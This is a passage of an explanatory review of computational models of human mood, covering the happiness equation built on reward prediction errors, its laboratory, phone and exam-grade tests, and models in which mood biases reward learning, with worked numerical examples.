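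The same result can therefore raise or lower happiness. Getting £0 from a gamble that could have paid £2 gives an expected value of 1 and an error of −1, which comes to −3 points with these weights. Getting £0 from a gamble that could have cost £2 gives +3. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that an airline might even cheer up passengers facing a one-hour delay by first telling them that there is a 50% chance of a six-hour one. If the alternative is no delay, they expect to lose three hours and end up losing one, so the error is +2 hours. The net effect is positive only if errors weigh more than 1.5 times as much as expectations, unless the passengers have already half forgotten the bad news. (The researchers add that mentioning a six-hour delay might have other bad consequences for the airline.)

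Substituting "reward minus expected value" for the prediction error makes it clearer what the equation implies about gambles:

effect of a gamble = w₃ × reward − (w₃ − w₂) × expected value

With the invented weights, this is 7 × reward − 3 × expected value. For a given expectation, a bigger win still makes people happier. If w₂ were zero, only the prediction error would count, and if w₂ equaled w₃, only the reward would. The claim that happiness depends on "whether things are going better than expected" and not on how well they are going is too strong if it means that reward size is irrelevant. People also become happier when they take a guaranteed reward, which has no prediction error in the equation.

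Eldar and colleagues reply that a good offer is itself a pleasant surprise, so the terms for certain reward and expected value can also be read as prediction errors. If offers in the task are usually worth 1, an offer worth 3 exceeds expectations by 2 before the participant wins anything. This reading is reasonable, but the gambling data can't confirm it. Subtracting the usual offer from the offer on every trial would change predicted happiness by a roughly constant amount, which adjusting w₀ would offset, so the equation would fit about equally well either way. To separate the two readings, experimenters would need to change the offers people are used to.

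### Results from the laboratory and the phone

Rutledge and colleagues first ran the task with 26 people in a brain scanner, who each made 150 choices and rated their happiness 63 times on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The participants started with £20 and finished with an average of £28.51, but their happiness did not change significantly between the beginning (60) and the end (54). During the task, their ratings typically changed by 17 points from one to the next. All three weights were positive on average, and the weight for expected value was smaller than the weight for prediction errors. The equation accounted for an average of 47% of the variation in a person's ratings. The average forgetting factor was 0.61, so £1 won five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of £1 won just now.

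People may not have known how much they had earned. In a second experiment, 22 participants could see their running total throughout. This time, those who earned more showed a larger rise in happiness (p = 0.042), and earnings explained 19% of the differences between people in that rise. The relationship was not significant after the researchers accounted for the last ten trials (p = 0.17), but with only 22 people they could easily have missed a moderate effect of wealth.

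In a third experiment, 21 participants saw the results of only half the gambles. People were happier after choosing a gamble with a higher expected value, even if they never learned what it had paid. When they did learn the result, happiness rose with the reward and fell with the expected value, as expected if people react to the difference between the two. A version of the equation with prediction errors fitted slightly better than one with plain gamble rewards, explaining a median of 43% of the variation against 39%. All 21 participants had also been in the scanner study, as had 11 of the 22 in the second experiment, so the laboratory samples were far from independent.

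The phone study is a much better check. In the app The Great Brain Experiment, 18,420 unpaid, anonymous players each made 30 choices for points and rated their happiness 12 times. Rutledge and colleagues divided them into 92 groups of about 200. The three weights were positive in every group, and prediction errors had a larger weight than expected value in all but one. The pattern also appeared when the researchers used only the first rating each player gave after a choice, before players had much chance to work out what the game was about.

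Other groups have since found much the same thing. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (Vanhasbroeck and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered replication, whose plan the team published before collecting data. FORRT's entry for *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, in an atlas of replications, describes the original results as "mostly confirmed". The largest recent test, *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 2,043 people, of whom 1,142 gambled and rated their happiness and 901 only filled in questionnaires. Prediction errors again outweighed expected value in all four gambling samples. With an added term for gradual mood drift over the session, the equation explained 64–69% of the variation in the three non-clinical samples and 47% in the clinical one.

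These studies mostly repeat the original task, so they show that the result is reliable but not that it holds for other kinds of reward and surprise. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) found that when people had to learn the odds, their happiness followed surprise about winning, not surprise about the amount won. *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* disputes an earlier study of perceptual decisions, which found that expectations and outcomes affected mood but prediction errors didn't. Using a modified task and analysis, it found that only prediction errors affected mood.

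### The striatal signal

Rutledge and colleagues scanned participants' brains because prediction errors have a well-studied counterpart there. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, and many of them connect to the ventral striatum. Functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity, showed that activity in the ventral striatum during choices and outcomes correlated with the happiness people reported afterwards. When a gamble's result appeared, this activity increased with the reward and decreased with the expected value, as a prediction error would.

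But when people were considering how happy they were, striatal activity had no relationship to their answers (p = 0.97). Their answers were related to activity in the right anterior insula, a region that earlier research had linked to awareness of emotion and the body. The researchers also tested whether striatal activity accounted statistically for the effect of past events on happiness and found no significant evidence that it did (p > 0.2). They suggest that the link may appear only when people need prediction errors to learn, which they did not in this task because they already knew the odds. Until someone shows this, the scans establish only that striatal activity and happiness respond to the same features of a gamble.

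### Is it a mood if it lasts a few minutes?

With a forgetting factor of 0.61, half of an event's effect disappears within a trial and a half, and less than 1% remains after ten trials, which took only a few minutes. Moods are supposed to last longer than that, so it would be strange to say that someone's mood changed completely several times during a half-hour game. Wang and colleagues accept that mood can persist for weeks and describe laboratory ratings as measuring the cumulative effect of events over minutes.

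The forgetting factor may be specific to the task, and the same kind of averaging may happen more slowly elsewhere. The factor does vary between tasks. *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward* reports an average of 0.40 for a version of the equation that includes only past rewards. People may also forget by event rather than by the clock, in which case an important surprise could affect them until something else important happened. We can't tell from the gambling task whether forgetting depends on events or time, because the trials came at a fairly steady pace.

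In a test with higher stakes, Villano, Heller and colleagues asked 249 students in introductory psychology courses to predict their midterm grades, then surveyed them by phone every 45 minutes for about eight hours after they saw the results. University of Miami's *The highs and lows of expectation in the real world* (2020) quotes Villano as saying that prediction errors affected the students' emotions much more than the grades did. The researchers chose the details of their model using 93 of the students and tested it on the other 156. In that second group, the weights for positive affect were 3.10 on the prediction error (p < 0.001) and 0.21 on the grade (p = 0.38). For negative affect, they were −2.69 on the error (p < 0.001) and −0.69 on the grade (p = 0.037), so a better grade reduced negative affect somewhat beyond the effect of the prediction error.

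As with the gambles, the grade itself still matters in this model, because it is part of the prediction error. Among students who expected the same result, those with better grades should feel better. The model adds that expectations matter too, so a student who expected a low grade should feel better than one who got the same grade but expected more. The effects also lasted far longer than those of a gamble, taking about six hours to fall by half for positive affect and about eight for negative affect.

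Villano and Heller (2024), in *Depression is associated with blunted affective responses to naturalistic reward prediction errors*, repeated the study in chemistry courses that students had to pass to remain on the path to medical school. Using data from 702 students, they estimated how a grade 15 points above or below expectation would change positive affect, measured in standard deviations of each student's usual ratings:

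| | On seeing the grade | After 7.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points better than expected | +0.71 | +0.14 |
| 15 points worse than expected | −1.94 | −0.65 |

A disappointment had nearly three times the immediate effect on mood of an equally large pleasant surprise. About a third of the disappointment's effect remained at the end of the day, compared with a fifth for the pleasant surprise. The 2014 equation gives all prediction errors the same weight, so it can't reproduce this difference without a separate weight for disappointments.

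Expectations are harder to measure in these studies than in a gamble, where the experimenter sets the odds. The chemistry students predicted their grades within half an hour of finishing the exam but waited days for the results, and students often become more pessimistic while they wait. Some of the surprises may therefore have been smaller or larger than the researchers calculated. Villano and Heller also acknowledge that feeling upset after an exam may have led some students to predict lower grades.

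Even so, the results are good evidence that prediction errors can affect people for more than a few minutes. It is less clear whether they affect mood. A student who is still miserable at dinner because of a chemistry grade is having a lasting reaction to one event, which is closer to an emotion than to a mood. The surveys did ask how happy, relaxed or irritable students felt in general, without mentioning the exam, so the grade had at least affected how they felt overall. But a running average combines many surprises, and the researchers examined one large surprise at a time. We have evidence that small surprises add up over minutes and that the effect of a large one lasts for hours, but these studies don't show that surprises add up over days.

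### A week of mood and learning

In *Decodability of Reward Learning Signals Predicts Mood Fluctuations*, Eldar, Roth and colleagues (2018) followed ten volunteers for a week. The volunteers reported their mood four times a day and played a learning game on their phones twice a day, completing 2,316 trials each. In the game, they had to learn which pictures were most likely to earn a coin, while a headband recorded electrical activity from the brain (EEG) and a chest strap recorded heart rate.

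The volunteers' choices suggested that they were learning in two ways at once. A fast process learned the value of a picture but lost it by the end of the day. A slow process took longer to learn the value but retained it, and even strengthened it by about 5% a day. Each process produced its own expectations and so its own prediction errors. The researchers trained a program to estimate these errors from the EEG and heart-rate recordings and measured its accuracy in each session.

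When the program read the fast process's errors more accurately from the EEG, the volunteer's mood tended to improve over the next four hours (regression coefficient 0.025, standard error 0.009). More accurate readings of the slow process's errors predicted better mood 24 hours later (0.053, standard error 0.021). Neither measure predicted mood at the other interval. The program could also read prediction errors from heart rate, but how accurately it did so was not significantly related to later mood.

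This is some evidence that mood and reward learning are connected over a whole day, and that the brain may track reward on more than one timescale. But it only weakly supports the running average, because the predictor was how clearly prediction errors showed up in the EEG, regardless of their sign. A session full of clearly readable disappointments would therefore predict better mood, whereas under the happiness equation it should make mood worse. Stronger reactions to prediction errors should make mood more changeable in both directions, and should improve it on average only if good surprises outweigh bad ones. The researchers interpret readability as a sign of how responsive people were to reward at the time, but leave its exact psychological meaning open. Ten people is also a very small sample for a claim about two separate timescales, even with so many trials from each.

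### The baseline in the equation

The baseline, w₀, is the part of the happiness equation most like a lasting mood, because it stays constant throughout a session. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* treats it as a person's set point for happiness. Wang and colleagues found that people with more depressive symptoms had lower baselines, although the correlation was modest (r = −0.17). Researchers estimate the baseline from the ratings, and the equation doesn't explain where it comes from. It could be a lasting effect of surprises before the experiment, or it could be unrelated to prediction errors.

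Depression might also change how strongly people react to surprises. In the chemistry courses, a grade 15 points better than expected lifted mood only about half as much in students with moderate depression as in students without depression. The two groups differed less after disappointing grades. Someone who gains little from good surprises but suffers nearly as much as others from bad ones would have a lower running average over a semester, even with the same luck. Short-lived reactions could then produce a long-lasting low mood. However, Villano and Heller measured depression before each exam, so their results fit equally well with low mood weakening the reaction.

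Wang and colleagues found a similar link in gambling once they separated symptoms specific to depression from those it shares with anxiety. People with more depression-specific symptoms reacted less to prediction errors. Earlier gambling studies had found no such difference. Wang and colleagues think anxiety may have hidden it, because people with more anxiety-specific symptoms in their non-clinical samples reacted slightly more strongly to prediction errors.

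## How mood changes what is learned from reward

The happiness equation describes how surprises change mood. Eldar and colleagues propose that mood then changes how good the next reward seems. A good mood makes the same reward seem better, so people learn to expect more from whatever provided it, and a bad mood has the opposite effect. Eldar and colleagues argue that this bias can speed up learning, because good surprises tend to come in groups.

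### Two trees

Imagine an animal that feeds from several fruit trees. In ordinary reinforcement learning it keeps a separate estimate for each tree, so a surprise at one tree has no effect on what it expects from the others. This is inefficient if a wet spring has made all the trees more productive. Ideally the animal would update every affected tree at once, but it would first have to know how many such influences there are and which trees each one affects. A simpler method is to keep one running average of recent surprises from all the trees and add it to each new reward as a bonus:

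new mood = old mood + η × (reward − old estimate − old mood)

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + f × old mood − old estimate)

The first equation is the running average of prediction errors from the previous section. The second adds the bonus to the ordinary learning rule. The mood scaling, f, sets how strongly mood affects perceived reward.

Suppose the animal expects 1 unit of fruit from tree A and 1 from tree B, but all trees now give 2. Both learning rates are 0.5, f is 1 and mood starts at zero. At tree A, the estimate rises to 1 + 0.5 × (2 + 0 − 1) = 1.5, and mood rises to 0.5. At tree B, the better mood makes the fruit seem worth 2.5, so the estimate rises to 1 + 0.5 × (2 + 0.5 − 1) = 1.75. Without mood it would have reached only 1.5. The animal then keeps alternating between the trees:

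| Visit | Mood on arrival | Estimate afterwards | Estimate without mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B, first | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| A, second | 0.75 | 2.125 | 1.75 |
| B, second | 0.63 | 2.19 | 1.75 |
| A, third | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.88 |
| B, third | 0.16 | 2.17 | 1.88 |
| A, fourth | −0.02 | 2.13 | 1.94 |
| B, fourth | −0.15 | 2.01 | 1.94 |

On the second visit to tree A, the estimate reaches 2.125, overshooting the true value of 2. It is still closer than the 1.75 of an animal without moods, so the bias has made the estimate more accurate. By the third visit, the bias makes it less accurate. The animal now expects 2.28, so the fruit disappoints it, and its mood drops below zero even though no tree has given less than 2.

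The bonus also helps when rewards follow a trend. If a single tree gives 1 unit more on every visit, an ordinary learner with a learning rate of 0.5 eventually underestimates each reward by 2 units. With the mood bonus, the shortfall is only 1 unit. Mood settles at 1, which with these settings equals the increase in reward per visit. In this sense, mood represents momentum. Eldar and colleagues give the example of fruit becoming more plentiful as spring arrives. In autumn, a low mood would help the animal lower its expectations in time to prepare for winter.

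The same mechanism causes errors when the animal's sources of reward are unrelated. If only tree A had improved, the animal would still have arrived at tree B in a mood of 0.5 and raised its estimate for that tree from the correct value of 1 to 1.25. Eldar and colleagues think that rewards may usually be connected, since successes in gaining skills, resources, status and mates often occur together. That is plausible, but they don't measure how often it is true, and the case for moods as an aid to learning depends on it.

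### From bias to mood swings

Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, used a slightly different model, in which mood multiplies the reward:

perceived reward = reward × b^mood

Mood here lies between −1 and 1. If b is 1, mood does not affect how large a reward seems. If b is 1.2, a reward of 10 seems like 10.95 to someone with a mood of 0.5 and like 9.13 to someone with a mood of −0.5. If b is below 1, a good mood makes rewards seem smaller, as when a small coin means little to someone who has just won the lottery.

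In this model, mood depends on the difference between expected and perceived reward, which creates a feedback loop. A good mood makes the next reward seem larger, so it comes as a bigger surprise and improves mood further. The loop ends when expectations catch up with the inflated rewards. Mood then returns to normal and rewards seem ordinary again, so they fall short of what the person has learned to expect. The disappointment lowers mood, and the process runs in reverse.

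This loop is weaker in the 2016 equations because mood depends on the actual reward. If mood depended on the perceived reward instead, the animal's estimate for tree A would climb to about 2.9 on the fourth visit and fall to about 1.3 on the eighth. Eldar and colleagues use the stronger loop to explain mood disorders, so their explanation fits the 2015 model better than their own 2016 equations.

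To see what the loop does over time, Eldar and Niv simulated a learner that received a reward of 10 again and again for 500 trials, with both learning rates set to 0.1. With b at 1, the learner came to expect 10 and its mood stayed level. With b at 1.2, its mood and expectations kept swinging and didn't settle. They also worked out a condition that guarantees endless swings, provided that something surprises the learner to begin with:

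b > e^[(1 / reward) × (1 + α / η)]

For the simulation, this gives a threshold of about 1.22, close to the value at which the swings appeared. If mood reacts ten times as fast as expectations, the threshold falls to about 1.12, so people whose moods change quickly and whose expectations change slowly should be the most vulnerable. The threshold also depends on reward size. It is about 7.4 for a reward of 1, so a bias that causes endless swings with large rewards may be harmless with small ones. But the size of a reward in the model depends on the unit the modeler chooses, so a value of b means little by itself.

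Eldar and Niv offer this loop as a possible explanation of bipolar disorder and of cyclothymia, in which moods cycle less severely. The loop could make a person's mood rise and fall repeatedly while their circumstances stayed the same. These cycles usually take months, so a laboratory experiment can test the separate links in the loop but can hardly follow a whole cycle.

Eldar and colleagues also describe how low mood could persist without any swings. If a person gains 1 or loses 1 equally often, but learns at a rate of 0.2 from good surprises and only 0.1 from bad ones, their expectation settles at around +0.33, although the true average is zero. Outcomes fall short of this expectation by 0.33 on average, so a running average of those errors stays negative indefinitely. On this account, some people may have low mood because they don't learn enough from disappointment.

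### Winning or losing seven dollars

To test whether mood changes the value of rewards, Eldar and Niv had 56 people play slot machines that paid 25 cents or nothing. Each of three games had three new machines, which paid out 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and the players had to learn by trial and error which were best. Between the first and second games, each player spun a wheel of fortune that Eldar and Niv had fixed so that half won $7 and half lost $7. On a scale from −5 to 5, the winners' mood rose by 0.38 and the losers' fell by 0.97. By the third game, their moods no longer differed significantly.

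At the end, the players chose between machines from different games without seeing the results. The important choices paired machines with the same odds, one from before the draw and one from after it. If a good mood makes 25 cents seem like more, winners should prefer the later machines and losers the earlier ones.

This happened only in players who scored high on the Hypomanic Personality Scale, a questionnaire. High scorers tend to have less stable moods and a greater risk of bipolar disorder. Low scorers showed no preference. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05), but it appeared both in the 30 people tested outside a brain scanner and in the 26 tested inside one. In the scanner, the striatum also responded more strongly to the 25-cent rewards in high scorers who had won, and more weakly in high scorers who had lost.

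The draw did not significantly affect how often the players thought each machine paid out (p = 0.88). This is evidence that mood changed how much they valued the payouts rather than how likely they thought the payouts were. The result fits poorly with the view that mood is a prior, at least in this task.

Eldar and Niv explain the difference between high and low scorers by saying that the bias makes some people's moods unstable. Their estimates of b from each player's choices were higher in people with higher scores (r = 0.30). But the draw may also have affected the high scorers' mood more (p = 0.005, or p = 0.06 after allowing for their mood before the draw), so the low scorers' mood may have changed too little to bias their choices. Adding the bias to the model didn't improve its account of the low scorers' behavior, but a small bias would be hard to detect in half of 56 people.

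If people with stable moods really don't have this bias, it looks more like a symptom than a normal aid to learning, which counts against the claim that it is useful. Even in the people who showed it, the bias was a mistake, because luck on the wheel didn't affect how much the slot machines paid.

Other evidence on unstable mood is less favorable to the feedback loop. *Neural signatures of risk-taking adaptions across health, bipolar disorder, and lithium treatment* reports that gains and losses in a game affected happiness about as much in people with bipolar disorder or symptoms of it as in people without. People with less stable moods made more random choices, which the feedback loop doesn't predict. But the study did not test the central claim of the 2015 experiment, because it related mood ratings to behavior in the game and did not compare rewards that people had learned about in different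 moods.

### An antidepressant and the effect of a win

Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the most common first treatment for depression, usually take some time to improve mood. If the drugs strengthened the effect of good moods on learning, patients would gradually value the things around them more, which would improve their mood.

In *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood*, Michely, Eldar and colleagues (2020) gave 64 healthy volunteers either 20 mg of the SSRI citalopram or a placebo every day for a week. The volunteers learned which pictures were likely to earn them 3 pence. The chance was 70% for some pictures and 30% for others. On the first and last days they also spun a wheel of fortune between two rounds of learning. Each volunteer won £7–9 on one of these days and lost a similar amount on the other.

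The volunteers preferred pictures they had learned about in a better mood to equally rewarding ones they had learned about in a worse mood (p = 0.004). This time, the bias appeared across the whole sample, not only in people with unstable moods. But half the volunteers were taking a drug that strengthened the bias, so this isn't a clean replication in untreated people.

Citalopram increased the preference for pictures learned after a win (p = 0.021) but had no detectable effect on the bias after a loss (p = 0.72). It didn't change how well the volunteers learned or how much the wheel changed their mood. We would expect this pattern if the drug acted on the link between mood and reward. The experiment doesn't show that this link explains recovery from depression, because the volunteers were healthy and nobody tracked whether the bias later improved their mood.

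One result doesn't fit the equations. The volunteers also saw some pictures from an earlier session without finding out whether they had earned anything. Citalopram strengthened the effect of a good mood on their later preference for these pictures too. Mood can't have inflated a reward they never saw, so it must also be able to change the value of a picture already in memory.

### Attempts to repeat the result

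*Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories* (Pulcu, Guinea and colleagues, 2024) describes two similar experiments at Oxford, in which 45 and 74 healthy volunteers learned about abstract shapes before and after a wheel-of-fortune draw. The researchers tested preferences at least a day later, when any effect of the draw on mood had probably worn off. In the first experiment, volunteers gave more weight to the odds of shapes they had learned about after a win than after a loss, though the difference was significant only after two days (p = 0.014), not after one (p = 0.08). In the second experiment, the difference was just significant (p = 0.047). The evidence is modest, but it comes from a separate group of researchers and suggests that a short-lived mood can affect preferences after it has passed.

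Winning or losing did not affect how well these volunteers chose while they were learning. *What is in the feedback?* compared people in happy, sad and neutral moods, and the sad group also learned no worse than the others. Both results are consistent with mood biasing what people learn. A mood that adds the same amount to every outcome leaves the difference between a good option and a bad one unchanged, so a person can still tell which is better. The bias should appear when people compare things they learned about in different moods.

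Mood may also affect learning in another way. Exploratory results in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* suggest that people adjust less after losses when they are happier, but the pattern appeared in only one of the two learning tasks.

Lavín, García and Fuentes (*Navigating Uncertainty*, 2024) fitted the 2015 equations to the choices of 22 people and concluded that mood affects both perceived reward and confidence. But they never asked the participants about their mood. "Mood" in the study is the running average that the model calculates, so the results can't confirm that this average corresponds to a mood.

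### From a quiz to a gamble

In these experiments, mood affects choices through what people have learned. *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making* (Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues, 2018) tested whether mood can also affect a choice directly. On each trial, participants answered a general-knowledge question and found out whether they were right. They then accepted or declined an unrelated challenge, squeezing a handgrip with about a quarter of their full strength. The target could be wide or narrow, and they could win or lose between €1 and €5. If they declined, they still had to squeeze, but for only 50 cents.

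The researchers manipulated the quiz so that participants had long runs of mostly right or mostly wrong answers. They never told participants their handgrip results, so nobody could learn to overvalue the challenge itself. The three groups had 15, 23 and 23 people. The second group rated their mood during the task, and the third did the task in a brain scanner without rating their mood.

Mood was better during the successful runs (p = 0.001). People in a better mood also accepted more challenges than the size of the target and the stakes would predict (p = 0.028). Success in the quiz had no detectable effect on how confident they were of hitting the target, so the better mood probably didn't work by making them overestimate their chances. In the scanner, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region linked to reward, was more active before the choice when the model predicted a good mood. Higher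 activity there went with giving more weight to possible gains. The anterior insula was more active when the model predicted a bad mood, and its activity went with giving more weight to possible losses.

The best model of the mood ratings included the loop that Eldar and Niv proposed. Correct answers improved mood, and a better mood made later feedback seem more positive (p = 0.01). But the model did not include expectations or prediction errors, which Vinckier and colleagues had expected to matter. A running total of right and wrong answers, with recent ones counting most, explained the ratings better. A bias in how people perceive outcomes could therefore arise whether mood averages surprises or accumulates successes and failures.

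A later study of the same kind of bias, *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions*, found that choices followed the mood that had built up over a series of answers, not just the latest answer. The moods lasted only minutes, though, and the study places them between emotional reactions and everyday moods.

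## Other accounts of what mood adds up

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to an average of prediction errors. Vinckier and colleagues favored a running total of right and wrong answers. Others have proposed that mood might depend on how good a person's choices have been, on surprises that help them learn the odds, or on how a whole session has gone since it began. Mood might also follow expectations that biased learning has pushed too low, or the speed at which the world is becoming more predictable. Each account makes the same predictions as a plain average of prediction errors in many situations, so the situations where their predictions differ are the useful ones for telling them apart.

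### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Bennett, Davidson and Niv (2022), in *A model of mood as integrated advantage*, propose that mood adds up the advantages of recent actions. An action's advantage is its value minus the average value of the actions available in the same situation, with each action weighted by how often the agent takes it. Mood is a leaky sum, with a forgetting factor γ like the one in the happiness equation:

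new mood = γ × old mood + advantage of the latest action

An agent rarely knows an action's true advantage, but a prediction error can serve as a rough estimate. Suppose a rat presses two levers equally often. The left lever gives 0 or 10 units of sucrose with equal probability, for an average of 5, and the right lever always gives 3. The rat's average reward is 4, so pressing left has an advantage of +1. Each left press produces a prediction error of −4 or +6, which also averages +1. So if the rat sees only the reward it receives, the two accounts predict much the same mood.

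Prediction error and advantage can differ when the agent also learns what the other action would have brought. Suppose a person plays two slot machines equally often, and each usually pays $5. Today the machine they choose pays $8, and a screen shows that the other would have paid $14. The prediction error is +$3, which should improve their mood. But the two payouts average $11, so the advantage of the choice is −$3, which should make their mood worse. The negative advantage would explain why people can be unhappy with a win when they have just missed a bigger one.

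The model also predicts that the same bad result hurts more after an unusual choice. Suppose someone takes one route to work nine days out of ten. One day they take the other route, which turns out to be worth 0, when the usual one would have been worth 10. The average for the situation is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so the advantage of the route they took is −9. If they had taken the usual route and it had been worth 0 while the other was worth 10, the average would have been 1 and the advantage only −1. The model makes a similar prediction about acting when one would normally do nothing.

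Bennett, Davidson and Niv also explain why such a sum might be useful to an agent. An agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which it takes each action, and it can improve the policy by making actions with a positive advantage more likely. Single outcomes are noisy, so a learner that responds only to the latest one will keep changing direction. Engineers reduce this problem by adding part of the previous change to each new one, a method called momentum. Doing this exactly would require a separate running average for every preference the agent can adjust. Bennett, Davidson and Niv propose that mood, a single number, approximates this with less computation, so that a good mood means recent changes in behavior are working. Eldar and colleagues instead use momentum to correct expectations when rewards are rising or falling, so in their account a good mood means that more reward is coming.

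The advantage model is supported mainly because it brings together several known effects on mood, rather than because it has outperformed the plain average in a direct test. Mood does seem to respond more when outcomes depend on what people do. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026) recruited 163 healthy volunteers for a lottery, a quiz or a set of picture puzzles. The average correlation between mood and the last three outcomes was 0.08 in the lottery, 0.21 in the quiz and 0.24 in the puzzles. But the tasks differed in other ways, including whether people received money or found out that they were right.

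The model has more difficulty explaining how pure luck affects mood. A player who spins a fixed wheel of fortune has no alternative to compare with the spin, so the spin's advantage should be zero. Yet in the experiments on mood and learning, winning and losing on such a wheel changed people's moods. The model can explain this if people use their surprise as an estimate of advantage even when their actions did not affect the outcome, but then it makes the same prediction as the plain average.

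### Surprises about the odds

A prediction error can concern the chance of winning or the amount won. Blain and Rutledge separated the two by asking 75 people to choose repeatedly between two racing cars. The prize for each car varied at random and was always visible, but people had to learn which car was more likely to win. In the stable version of the task, one car won 80% of the time throughout. In the volatile version, the better car changed every 20 races.

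The probability prediction error is 1 minus the estimated chance of winning if the car wins, and 0 minus that chance if it loses. Suppose someone gives a car an 80% chance of winning and it wins. The probability prediction error is 0.2 whatever the prize. The reward prediction error, which is the prize minus the expected prize, is 10 if the prize was 50 points (50 − 40) but only 2 if it was 10 points (10 − 8). Only the probability prediction error helps people choose between the cars later, because the size of the prize in one race has no bearing on the next.

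Probability errors explained 50% of the variation in happiness in the stable version and 44% in the volatile one, compared with 38% and 39% for reward errors. Adding the estimated chance of winning raised the figures for probability errors to 58% and 62%. When the car less likely to win was the better bet because its prize was larger, people chose it 61% of the time in the stable version and 76% in the volatile one. Prize size therefore affected people's choices much more clearly than their happiness afterwards.

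Blain and Rutledge conclude that happiness depends on learning, but some of their other results fit this less well. People learned about three times as fast in the volatile version (a learning rate of 0.47, against 0.16), as they should when old races soon become irrelevant. But the forgetting factor for happiness hardly differed between the versions (0.63 and 0.59), and probability errors affected happiness slightly less in the volatile version, where there was more to learn. Happiness seems to depend on the same kind of error as learning does, but without the same adjustment to the environment.

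Learning something does not in itself make people happy. A favorite's defeat is very informative, with a probability error of −0.8, but people's happiness averaged about 34 out of 100 after losing and about 63 after winning.

### Do expectations matter at all?

An even simpler model of the car races counts only wins and losses and ignores expectations. It explained 57% of the variation in happiness in the stable version and 63% in the volatile one, almost as much as the best model with probability errors. The two models are closely related because, as in the happiness equation, expectations would cancel out if they had the same weight as errors, leaving only the result. Errors had more weight than expectations in both versions, so expectations did seem to reduce the pleasure of a win. Blain and Rutledge also tested whether expectations explained any of the variation that the win–loss model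 did not, and found a weak effect in the stable version (p = 0.03) and none in the volatile one (p = 0.51). They suggest that people may have had no firm expectations just after the better car changed.

Carrillo and colleagues compared models using all three of their tasks, and the model that best explained the ratings included outcomes but not expectations. They could measure expectations only roughly in two of the tasks, using how earlier participants had done on the quiz questions and how confident people were about the puzzles. Poor measurement could make expectations look unimportant. In the lottery, however, the researchers could calculate the expected value exactly, and they found no sign that a different model was more common there.

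What mood adds up may also vary between people. *Mood computational mechanisms underlying increased risk behavior in adolescent suicidal patients* reports that prediction errors affected mood more than expected value did in healthy participants, but not significantly more in the patients. For the patients, the original happiness equation did no better than a model containing only the rewards they received. If expected value and prediction errors had equal weights, expectations would again have canceled out.

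### The weight of early events

The happiness equation gives the most weight to recent events. Keren, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood*, tested the opposite idea, that the first events in a session have the largest effect. They used a similar gambling task but changed what counts as an expectation:

expectation on trial t = average of all outcomes before trial t

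The prediction error is the latest outcome minus the expectation, which is the average of all earlier outcomes. Mood adds up past expectations and past errors, both with a forgetting factor. The first outcome makes up the whole of the next expectation and part of every later one. A person who wins 4, then 0, then 2 starts the following trials with expectations of 4, 2 and 2. The tenth outcome makes up only a tenth of the next expectation.

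Early outcomes therefore dominate the part of mood that comes from expectations, but recent outcomes still dominate the part that comes from errors. Which effect wins overall depends on how quickly people forget. Suppose expectations have a weight of 3 and errors a weight of 2. After five trials, one extra unit of reward on each trial would have changed mood by these amounts:

| Extra unit received on | Slow forgetting (γ = 0.9) | Fast forgetting (γ = 0.6) |
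|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Trial 2 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Trial 3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Trial 4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Trial 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The same equation gives the most weight to the first reward when forgetting is slow and to the latest reward when forgetting is fast. Keren and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the error term, they can't simply conclude that early events matter more for mood as a whole. They report that expectations had larger weights than errors (p = 0.009). This reverses the pattern in the 2014 study, although "expectation" there referred only to the current gamble. If expectations weigh more, a history of good outcomes improves mood overall instead of making the next outcome disappointing.

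The researchers compared the models by predicting each mood rating from the ratings before it. With random gambles, the median squared error was 0.0165 for the new model and 0.0171 for the original, a difference of about 4% (one-sided p = 0.03, 60 people). The difference was larger when good and bad surprises came in blocks that a computer adjusted to each person's reactions (0.0137 against 0.0160, 80 people), and larger still in 43 adolescents with depression who did the same task (0.0043 against 0.0072).

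The model has done best in sessions that began with a block of good surprises. Keren and colleagues consider whether good surprises simply have long-lasting effects, and reply that the model also outperformed the alternatives when gambles were random. This partly answers the concern, but the advantage there was small. An average of all past outcomes also changes slowly, so it may reflect gradual changes in mood that are unrelated to outcomes. Mood did fall during the random version (p = 0.006), and the equations had no term for the passage of time.

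The researchers also found that activity in two frontal brain regions, just before people rated their mood, was higher in those whose mood depended more on expectations. This correlation doesn't show that early events have a special role. No session lasted longer than 40 minutes, so the results don't show that childhood, or even the start of a bad week, has a similar influence.

### Learning more from bad surprises

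The person in the earlier example learns too little from bad surprises, but someone can also learn too much from them. Suppose a person wins or loses $1 equally often, with a learning rate of 0.1 after good surprises and 0.2 after bad ones. Their value estimate will settle at about −$0.33, below the true average of $0, because at that point a win raises it by 0.1 × $1.33 and a loss lowers it by the same amount, 0.2 × $0.67. If the outcomes didn't vary, this bias would disappear.

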